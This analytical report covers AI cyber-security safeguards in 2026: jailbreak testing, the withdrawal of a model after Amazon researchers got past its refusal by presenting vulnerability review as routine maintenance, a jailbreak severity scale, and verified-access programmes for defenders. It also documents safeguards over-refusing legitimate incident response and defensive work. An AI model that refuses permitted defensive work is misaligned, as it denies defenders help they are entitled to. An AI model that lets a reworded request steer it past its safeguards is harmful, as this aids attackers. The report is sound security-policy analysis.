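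What counted as a successful attack had also changed since June. Fable 5.1's policy lets anyone use it to look for flaws in source code, so getting it to find one does not count. Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker, trained on a range of red-teaming strategies, on 24 pieces of code with known flaws. The attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrate them, both of which the policy permits, but it never got a working exploit. Under a stricter policy, some of these runs might have counted as successful attacks.

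Gray Swan also tried to extract information through ordinary conversation, using 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. It obtained useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. By the rule of three, the true success rate on the harmful questions could still be as high as about 3%. The test is still valuable because Gray Swan wrote the tasks independently, whereas Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs reused tasks from Anthropic's earlier tests. A lab that tunes its safeguards against one set of tasks for several months may do better on those tasks than on new ones.

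10a Labs sent more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and could not get anything usable in an attack. Overall, outside testers found less in Fable 5.1 than they had in Fable 5. Trajectory Labs got a Firefox exploit from the stand-in model in June, but no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone in September.

### Recall tests and saturation

Attackers look for a single gap, so even a long series of attacks may leave most kinds of harmful request untried. A recall test covers more of them. The lab runs the safeguards on examples it has labelled as harmful and counts how many they flag. Anthropic's test for Fable 5.1 included both prohibited uses and high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits.

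Fable 5.1's safeguards scored so close to the maximum that they saturated the test, which can no longer rank good safeguards or show whether an update has improved them. On a test with 1,000 harmful requests, a classifier that misses one in 1,000 on average has a 37% chance of a perfect score, and one that misses one in 10,000 has a 90% chance. Both could easily score 100%, although the first lets through ten times as many harmful requests.

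The test is still worth running because it can show when an update has damaged the safeguards. Results also still differ between some models on Anthropic's separate test of looking for flaws in compiled programs, where the safeguards on Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, missed part of the forbidden traffic.

A larger set of similar examples would measure low miss rates more precisely, but the examples would still be fixed, which is the more serious limitation. The unnamed partner's results in June had already shown that safeguards can do well against fixed attacks and still fail against adaptive ones. The same caution applies to the classifier that Anthropic added after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Fable 5. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). This is good evidence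 that Anthropic closed one gap, but it does not measure how hard the next one will be to find.

Recall must also be weighed against false positives. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as its predecessor's, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). If both claims are true, most of the drop came from blocking fewer harmless requests. In the earlier example with a wide safety margin, the filter blocked 980 harmful exchanges and 2,997 harmless ones. Cutting total blocks by 55% while still catching all 980 harmful exchanges would reduce the number of harmless ones blocked by 73%, to about 810.

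The condition matters because a lab can also reduce blocks by raising the threshold, which would let more attacks through. A saturated recall test might not detect the difference. Anthropic would need adaptive attacks, such as rewind-attacker, to show that Fable 5.2 had become more precise without becoming easier to break.

### British tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards

AISI has tested the hacking safeguards of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of its universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol let the model work through long tasks, but its jailbreak of Fable 5 did not reliably allow this. Fable 5's safeguards therefore seem stronger on the tasks that matter most.

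AISI cautioned that its Fable 5 results are not directly comparable with its other tests, and that the time and effort it spent do not measure how robust the safeguards are relative to others. Its testers had inside information about GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, which would have made their work much easier. The Fable 5 findings came from a short, unfinished test. AISI might have found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 with another week, and might have needed much longer with GPT-5.6 Sol if it had seen only what an ordinary customer sees.

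A fair comparison would give the same testers the same tasks, with equal time and equal access for each system. Both labs would have to prohibit those tasks, because one lab may allow a request that breaks the other's rules.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers the first two years of that work. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they tested, though the strength of protection varied greatly. But AISI's testers had begun to take longer to find universal jailbreaks. The partial successes against Fable 5 fit that trend, because the safeguards slowed AISI's experts but did not stop them completely.

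Google is harder to compare. AISI's September 2025 account of its work with developers on model security covers Anthropic and OpenAI. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, includes Google, but it compares how openly and verifiably the three companies report their tests and does not involve attacking the models. A company can document its tests well and still have weak safeguards, so this kind of review can't show whether Google's models are harder or easier to misuse for hacking than Fable 5.

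## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to withdraw it three days later. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of its safeguards against hacking, and the US government responded by placing export controls on the model. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this as the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model.

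The order, which arrived on 12 June, barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. On 26 June, the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and Poireault reported that they run and defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return the next day, as Stanciuc reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

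### The government's reasons

The government published very little of its reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern, and officials offered evidence only verbally. The administration referred to a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* says officials reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too. CNAS says Anthropic had not immediately fixed the jailbreak and disabled access.

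Export controls are an odd response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal can use one as easily as a foreign spy can. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, thinks the real aim was to stop everyone from using the model. In Stokel-Walker's *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (2026), Swire compares the order to the US rules of the early 1990s that treated encryption products as munitions. It is also unclear why the order covered Mythos 5. That model had looser safeguards by design, so a jailbreak of Fable did not make it more dangerous.

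Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because every lab's safeguards have such gaps. This argument has some support, since AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April and the government did not restrict that model. However, GPT-5.5 is much worse at building exploits than the model underneath Fable 5, so a gap in Fable's safeguards could give attackers more help.

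### What the Amazon researchers did

The best outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created some of the first bug bounties. Anthropic privately sent her the research paper, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. Presenting the task as ordinary maintenance got past the refusal, and the researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether a patch works.

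Moussouris does not consider this a bypass, because finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is what defenders do every day. Dozens of other security professionals joined her in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. By her account, the other signers had not read the paper, so the letter is weak evidence of how serious the jailbreak was, though it is good evidence of how much they valued the models.

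Anthropic's description changed slightly. On 12 June, it said that the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June, it said that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. This may be the same kind of code as Moussouris's test scripts, since a good way to test a patch is to try the attack it should stop. Anthropic called the episode a borderline case that fell within its safety margin of probably harmless requests. That description is reasonable for finding known flaws but harder to accept for the exploit, because Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 put exploit development in a category that the classifiers should always block.

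### Did the jailbreak give attackers anything new?

Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same things. In its tests, many models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also found the flaws described in the Amazon report. All eight models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

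If the tests were sound, an attacker gained nothing from those outputs. Kimi K2.7 matters most here because it is an open Chinese model, so US export controls cannot take it away from anyone. Anthropic also said that other public models could, without any jailbreak, find the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed.

The comparison does not establish what the technique would have produced on harder code, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish strong models from weak ones. Suppose a strong model finds 99% of easy flaws and 60% of hard ones, while a weak model finds 98% and 10%. On a test of 20 easy flaws, the strong model has an 82% chance of finding them all and the weak model has a 67% chance, so they could easily get the same score even though the strong model finds six times as many hard flaws.

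A better experiment would use tasks that Mythos 5 can complete and Opus 4.8 cannot. If the Amazon technique got Fable 5 to complete them, it would give attackers real uplift, however trivial the flaws it originally reported. If Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8, Anthropic would be right. Anthropic published results only for the reported flaws. The technique might have failed on longer tasks, because Fable's classifiers flagged nearly every run in the ExploitBench test, though the agent in that test did not disguise what it was doing.

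Anthropic also didn't say how reliably the weaker models succeeded, and gave no success rates, costs or numbers of attempts. A model that finds a flaw once in 20 tries, among many false alarms, is much less useful to an attacker than one that finds it every time. Some models may also have recognised the known flaws from their training data, which they could not have done with the planted ones. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, while its best product was off the market. The open letter made the same claim about other models, but its signatories hadn't read the paper, so they were in a poor position to check the claim.

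Even if the outputs were harmless, the government could reasonably worry about how the researchers got them. If a simple change of wording can get past one refusal, other changes might get past more important ones. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Moussouris found the technique simple, though she thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. The Amazon report confirmed a weakness that Anthropic had already disclosed at the launch, when it said that AISI's testers had got answers to single hacking questions within hours. Neither the report nor AISI's early testing showed that an attacker could reliably use Fable 5 to carry out a long attack.

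### The repaired classifier

Anthropic worked with the government on an improved classifier that targets the behaviour described in the report. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the other cases, according to Anthropic, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The classifier blocks the reported technique, so she was wrong if that counts as a fix. But she was right that the model would become worse for defenders, because the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how many more. After the model returned, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

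The benefit is less clear. When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same flaws and produce the same exploit demonstration. For those flaws, the classifier therefore withholds almost nothing from an attacker. It is useful only if the technique would also have worked on problems too hard for Opus 4.8, a question Anthropic's comparison left open. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave no uplift, the classifier mainly inconvenienced programmers.

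Anthropic later relaxed the rule. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for flaws in source code, so much of what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do in June no longer requires a jailbreak.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the repair. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Their view is useful evidence because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. But it is a general judgment, reported without figures by the company under test. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* credits CAISI with independently verifying the 99% figure, a stronger claim than Anthropic's announcement makes. CAISI's reported view of the old safeguards is also hard to reconcile with the order, although officials could have thought them strong but still not strong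 enough for a model this capable.

In the settlement, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify it promptly of significant jailbreaks. Anthropic also began setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The two sides had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was, so Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders access to Mythos. The scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have long used to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic published the draft in July 2026, and it rates a jailbreak on four axes.

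| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or models can do the same | Expert-level output with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target, task or attack it works on | A single flaw | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to get from the technique to an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
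| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Months of specialist work, or a reporter who keeps it secret | Already public |

The evaluator adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding the scores makes sense on such a scale because an extra point on any axis can represent the same multiplication of risk, such as a doubling.

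If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and it gets CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Without this rule, a trick that gives attackers nothing could get a high rating just for being famous. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that turns off a model's safeguards across many hacking tasks gets CJS-4, while a database attack copied from common tutorials gets CJS-0.

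Evaluators may raise the calculated level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they may not lower it. They might raise it if a jailbreak has no quick fix, becomes more dangerous when combined with another, or has already revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool used by a vast number of Java programs. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been very large, because the attacker could have broken into countless systems that nobody knew to patch. If someone gets the same answer from a jailbroken model today, the gain is zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Scoring then stops, and the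 jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

The example also shows why evaluators need discretion to raise a score. A technique that works on only one flaw gets zero for breadth, which lowers the total even if that flaw is Log4Shell. An evaluator in 2021 could have raised the level because of how much damage that single output could do.

### Who sets the baseline

Capability gain depends on what the evaluator considers already available, and this judgement matters a great deal because a score of zero makes the whole rating CJS-0. On Anthropic's findings, the Amazon technique had zero capability gain, so it gets CJS-0 and needs no response. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4, and a more cautious evaluator gives the technique 1 for capability gain, 2 each for breadth and ease, and 4 for discoverability, because the press has described it widely. Changing capability gain from 0 to 1 would then move the technique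 from CJS-0 to a total of 9 out of 16, around the middle of the scale.

The company whose model is under test has an obvious interest in choosing 0. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the labs, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that labs listen to reports but dispute the severity and decide by themselves when to update their safeguards. Resilient Cyber's author is also concerned about labs owning the scale and would prefer that an independent standards body run it. The author suggests OWASP, a security non-profit that was already developing a scoring system for AI flaws in general, and is a founding member of that project. CNAS had proposed giving the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each jailbreak and test it on models from several companies. This would have settled much of the argument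 over Fable 5, because someone other than Anthropic would have run the comparison.

A second difficulty is that weakly protected models lower the scores given to jailbreaks of other models. In July 2026, FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. If an evaluator counts anything an attacker can get from those two for $300 as already available, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that provides the same help adds almost nothing. This accurately describes the attacker's options, but it also means that one lab's careless safeguards make its competitors' failures look less serious, and every lab can point to another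 that is just as bad.

Small gains can also add up without ever receiving a high score. Suppose each new jailbreak makes attackers 10% more productive than they were with the tools already available, and evaluators round this down to zero. Once attackers are using a jailbreak, it becomes part of the baseline for the next one. After ten such steps, attackers are 2.6 times as productive as at the start (1.1^10), and after 20 they are 6.7 times as productive, yet every jailbreak got CJS-0. The draft lets evaluators raise a score when several open findings are worse in combination, but it has no provision for gains that accumulate over time. Evaluators could address this by publishing a second score against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2026. Labs would still use the current score to decide how urgently to respond, and could use the second to track attackers' total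 gains since that date.

Resilient Cyber's other main criticism is that the scale ignores what the jailbroken model can access. A customer-service chatbot and an agent that controls a company's servers pose very different risks, even if the same jailbreak works on both. CVSS had a similar weakness, and the US government's cyber-defence agency has stopped using CVSS scores to set patching deadlines. The criticism applies best when an attacker hijacks another company's agent. An attacker who rents a model can connect it to whatever tools the attack requires, so the model's original setting matters less.

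One of CNAS's four axes, "depth", would be useful here. It describes whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation or a long agentic task. Anthropic's scale covers depth only indirectly, through breadth and ease of weaponization, yet depth was the main distinction in AISI's tests of Fable 5.

By November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had proposed its own CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble the axes in Anthropic's draft. A common scale would make it harder for one lab to choose criteria that favor its own models, but companies would still be writing the scale used to rate their own models.

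## Trusted Access for Cyber: looser safeguards for verified defenders

Penetration testers imitate attackers and incident responders investigate them, so both send models requests involving exploits, malware and stolen passwords. Safeguards against hacking often block these requests. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program are verified-access programmes meant to let such users' requests through.

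### How often the safeguards block defenders

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said fewer than 5% of sessions fell back to the weaker Opus 4.8. That figure includes requests about biology and chemistry, and it averages over all users, most of whom do no security work. If security professionals accounted for one session in 100 and all of their sessions fell back, they would add only one percentage point to the total.

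Some of them seem to have had a much higher rate. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, tried Fable 5 on routine incident response, detection and basic forensics. CSO Online's *Anthropic releases Mythos-class Fable 5 model with safeguards for cyber risks* (2026) reports that the model automatically sent this work to Opus 4.8. Lee was one user doing initial tests, but Anthropic classes incident response and log analysis as benign, so these were false positives by the company's definition.

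Users of weaker models had made similar complaints. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a practitioner who asked Claude Code about a worm that targeted Claude Code, and got a policy block with a link to the verification programme. By August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading labs' models.

Anthropic reduced the problem in September with Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer hacking-related interventions per session. Part of that drop probably comes from a looser policy rather than a more accurate classifier, because Anthropic also began letting everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. If the further 55% cut reported for Fable 5.2 applied to the same users, every ten interventions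 in June would have fallen to about two by November.

In a separate test, Anthropic sampled security-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and checked how many the safeguards on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 would block. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer. The sample leaves out penetration testers, who would gain little from a more accurate classifier because Fable blocks their work on purpose.

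### Hugging Face's incident responders

The most prominent complaint came from Hugging Face in July 2026, after OpenAI's test agents had broken into its systems. Its responders wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they first tried frontier models behind commercial APIs. The requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own machines and finished the work in hours instead of the usual days.

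Hugging Face did not name the models that had blocked it, so it is unclear whose safeguards were at fault. The investigators were at a disadvantage because they had to work within full safeguards, while the intruding agents were running with reduced refusals for a test.

OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber afterwards (OpenAI, 2026). Membership might have prevented the lockout, but a company under attack can't wait for its application to be approved. Anthropic now aims to complete its fastest reviews within two days, and approved users may still have some requests wrongly blocked. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. This also keeps the attacker's data and any stolen credentials in the logs inside the company, which verified access to a hosted model can't do.

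### How OpenAI's programme grew

OpenAI started the programme on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Under OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), individuals could verify their identity to reduce interruptions, and research teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. Verified users were still banned from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems without permission.

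For individuals, the check involves a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processes (Willison, April 2026). It establishes who the user is, but not whether that person has permission to test a particular network.

On 14 April, OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. It also added tiers, the highest of which gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled software without its source code. Because this model was more permissive, OpenAI first released it to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned that such models might not be available with zero data retention, especially through other companies' platforms, where OpenAI knows less about who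 the user is.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) compares how three access tiers respond to a request for a working demonstration of a published flaw. An ordinary user of GPT-5.5 was blocked or offered safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. A verified defender got the working demonstration. When the user then asked to run it against a live server, the verified version of GPT-5.5 declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber complied. The published request contained no proof that the user owned the server. At the top tier, protection against misuse therefore depends heavily on choosing the right users and monitoring what they do.

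In August, OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers of Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders. Daybreak Blue gives approved users OpenAI's general models without the outer layer of classifiers, for work such as code review, malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red gives them specialised models, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber, for developing exploits and testing live systems.

OpenAI measured the difference on a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing logins or chaining exploits. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives these completion rates.

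| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference here, because GPT-5.6 Sol's own training still led it to refuse. To avoid these refusals for trusted users, OpenAI had to train a separate model. Anthropic avoids this step because it relies on classifiers.

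However, the 2.0% figure understates what a Daybreak Blue user can do. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access built browser exploits and outperformed GPT-5.6-Cyber within the standard 300 turns. Sol evidently refuses blunt requests for attack tools far more often than it refuses the same kind of work inside a structured research task. GPT-5.6-Cyber also wrote worse vulnerability reports, so Daybreak Blue may be the better choice for many defenders as well as the easier one to get.

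With GPT-6 Astra, misuse of trusted access could do more harm. OpenAI at first let only a small group of alpha testers use the model for advanced security work, and planned to add Daybreak Blue users later. The exploit results OpenAI published before the launch show what Astra can do with Daybreak Blue access. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, and while working on a newer set of 20 browser flaws, it found and used two zero-days that were not in the set. Anyone who took over a Daybreak Blue account with access to Astra would have the same abilities.

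By then, according to OpenAI, the programme included thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, including security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's September approval e-mail, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), limited the looser safeguards to the uses the applicant had described. Prohibited activities remained blocked, including mass data theft and work on the servers that attackers use to control compromised machines.

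The programme now has three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, exploit development, imitating real attackers | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
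| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for review | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Defense Access has the lightest requirements. Individuals show a government photo ID, describe their work, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their business registration details and state that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

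Red Team Access requires evidence of a track record. A testing firm can qualify with an accreditation, membership of a recognised industry body, or public credit for finding a flaw. A company's in-house team must document its security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The organisation must also state that it runs background checks on staff and controls their devices.

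Besides cryptanalysis, the activities that remain off limits in every tier include extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage and election interference. Anthropic also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent, but this rule will not stop competent criminals, who will leave their intent unstated.

These tiers apply to a customer's work on its own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval for each service. In an approved managed service, the firm's own staff operate the model and the client receives only the finished report or patch. Anthropic has also begun approving some defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but it does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts.

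The distinction follows from an argument in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) that most of the danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack. Someone who receives only a suggested patch has much less opportunity to do this, so a hospital can benefit from Mythos without Anthropic having to trust everyone who works there. A finished product is less useful in an unusual incident, though, because responders need to ask questions that the product's designers did not foresee.

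### Admission to Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose the users of Mythos itself before opening the model to verified customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, reported the launch of Project Glasswing on 7 April. About 50 organisations received Claude Mythos Preview, then unreleased, to look for flaws in their own software before other models became as capable.

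Anthropic says it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries in June, after consulting the US government, and required each to meet its security standards first. The new members included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also joined. IDM reported that Anthropic planned to prioritise critical infrastructure, maintainers of open-source software and safety testers in later rounds.

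Existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access in October without a new review for current models. In April, Anthropic had offered Mythos only to organisations it picked. By October, an independent researcher with a passport and a paid account could apply for a newer version, though the safeguards against developing exploits stayed on. Anthropic could offer this because it had learned to relax the safeguards in stages.

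### What an identity check can catch

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton), by a security researcher, compares the programme with "know your customer" rules, which require banks to tie every account to a real identity. US law made banks liable for what criminals did with their services, even if the banks had deliberately avoided finding out. Verification by an AI lab similarly keeps out criminals who want to stay anonymous and makes bans harder to evade.

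Identity checks at sign-up don't prevent someone from stealing an account later, so both labs also regulate how members log in. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September, because an attacker cannot steal a physical key with a fake login page. Anthropic's Defense Access limits API keys to seven days and bans long-lived ones from 15 December. The extortion group that used one stolen key for three weeks would have needed at least three keys under the seven-day limit.

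Insiders are harder to stop. A dishonest employee of a real testing firm passes the check because the firm, the job and the identity are all genuine. Monitoring might reveal the misuse, and Anthropic requires data retention and, by default, human review of automated warnings, with exceptions for organisations that have a retention exemption. But penetration testers send alarming requests every day. If one in 10,000 exploit requests from verified testers is malicious, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones will raise about 100 false alarms for each malicious request. A reviewer would usually need to see the tester's contract with the client to tell whether a request is legitimate.

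Careless partners are already a problem. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was hosted, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. It had been using the model since then, though reportedly not for cyberattacks.

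The Next Web reported that Anthropic was investigating access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that the problem extended beyond it. The leak therefore came through an Anthropic supplier rather than a member of Glasswing, so stricter vetting of members would not have prevented it. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the member companies probably had access. He also inferred that China must already have the model, but the Discord case is not evidence of that.

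The risk of a leak rises with the number of authorised users. If each user has a one in 10,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in, through malice or carelessness, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 10% with 1,000 users and 63% with 10,000. This is a good reason for Anthropic to cap the seats in its upper tiers. It also limits how long any lab can rely on restricting a model to trusted users as their number grows.

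### Who is left out

OpenAI presents its programme as more open than Glasswing. In April, a week after Glasswing began with a hand-picked group, OpenAI said that a company should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promised objective criteria and automated checks. In practice, both labs have a broad lower tier and a narrow upper one, and staff at each lab still approve the most permissive access.

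The rules are hardest on small firms and independent researchers. Anthropic does not give individuals Red Team Access, however experienced they are, so a freelance researcher can confirm a flaw but cannot develop a full exploit for it. To qualify, a small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and evidence of recent work. A one-person firm can still qualify if it has recently received public credit for finding a flaw. OpenAI's August announcement, by contrast, opened both Daybreak tiers to approved individuals.

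Access can depend on the platform as well as the person. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user who wanted to join the program learned that only enterprise teams could. Anthropic now accepts applications through platforms that support the program. On Amazon's Bedrock service, only organisations with a data-retention exemption can join, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of safety warnings.

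These limits are defensible because a stolen or misused red-team account could cause far more damage than a wrongly refused researcher would have prevented, and a large company can better afford background checks and managed devices. But small organisations need defending too, and attackers do not have to apply for access. OpenAI has partly addressed this by approving Accenture, CrowdStrike and other established security companies to build the models into their services, and says these partners can use either Daybreak tier. Small firms can then buy protection they could not get directly, although independent testers may compete with companies that have better tools.

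Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, favours open models instead, arguing that they let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission" and put the same tools in everyone's hands (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform freely. This is convincing for log analysis, since GLM-5.2 did the job. It is much weaker for developing new exploits against hardened systems, where the leading American models are ahead and restricting them still denies attackers some capability. Hugging Face also depends commercially on open models, and it took a more moderate position in its own disclosure, stating that the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models.

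The incident nevertheless led critics to organise. Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, with more than 40 members, partly out of frustration at what had happened to Hugging Face. Platformer considers it mostly a lobbying effort by companies that want to prevent limits on open models.

### The part governments play

Some of the restrictions that defenders blame on the labs came from the US government. Forlini reports that the Trump administration at first asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its safeguards against hacking. Platformer reports that the administration forced the labs to limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. After the June export-control order against Fable 5, labs had good reason to block too much rather than too little.

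US officials also help Anthropic review every new application for Specialized Access. They may know about threats that a company does not, and few people would want a lab to decide alone who may practise attacks on a power grid. But this means the US government helps decide whether a foreign grid operator can use the best available tool to test its own network.

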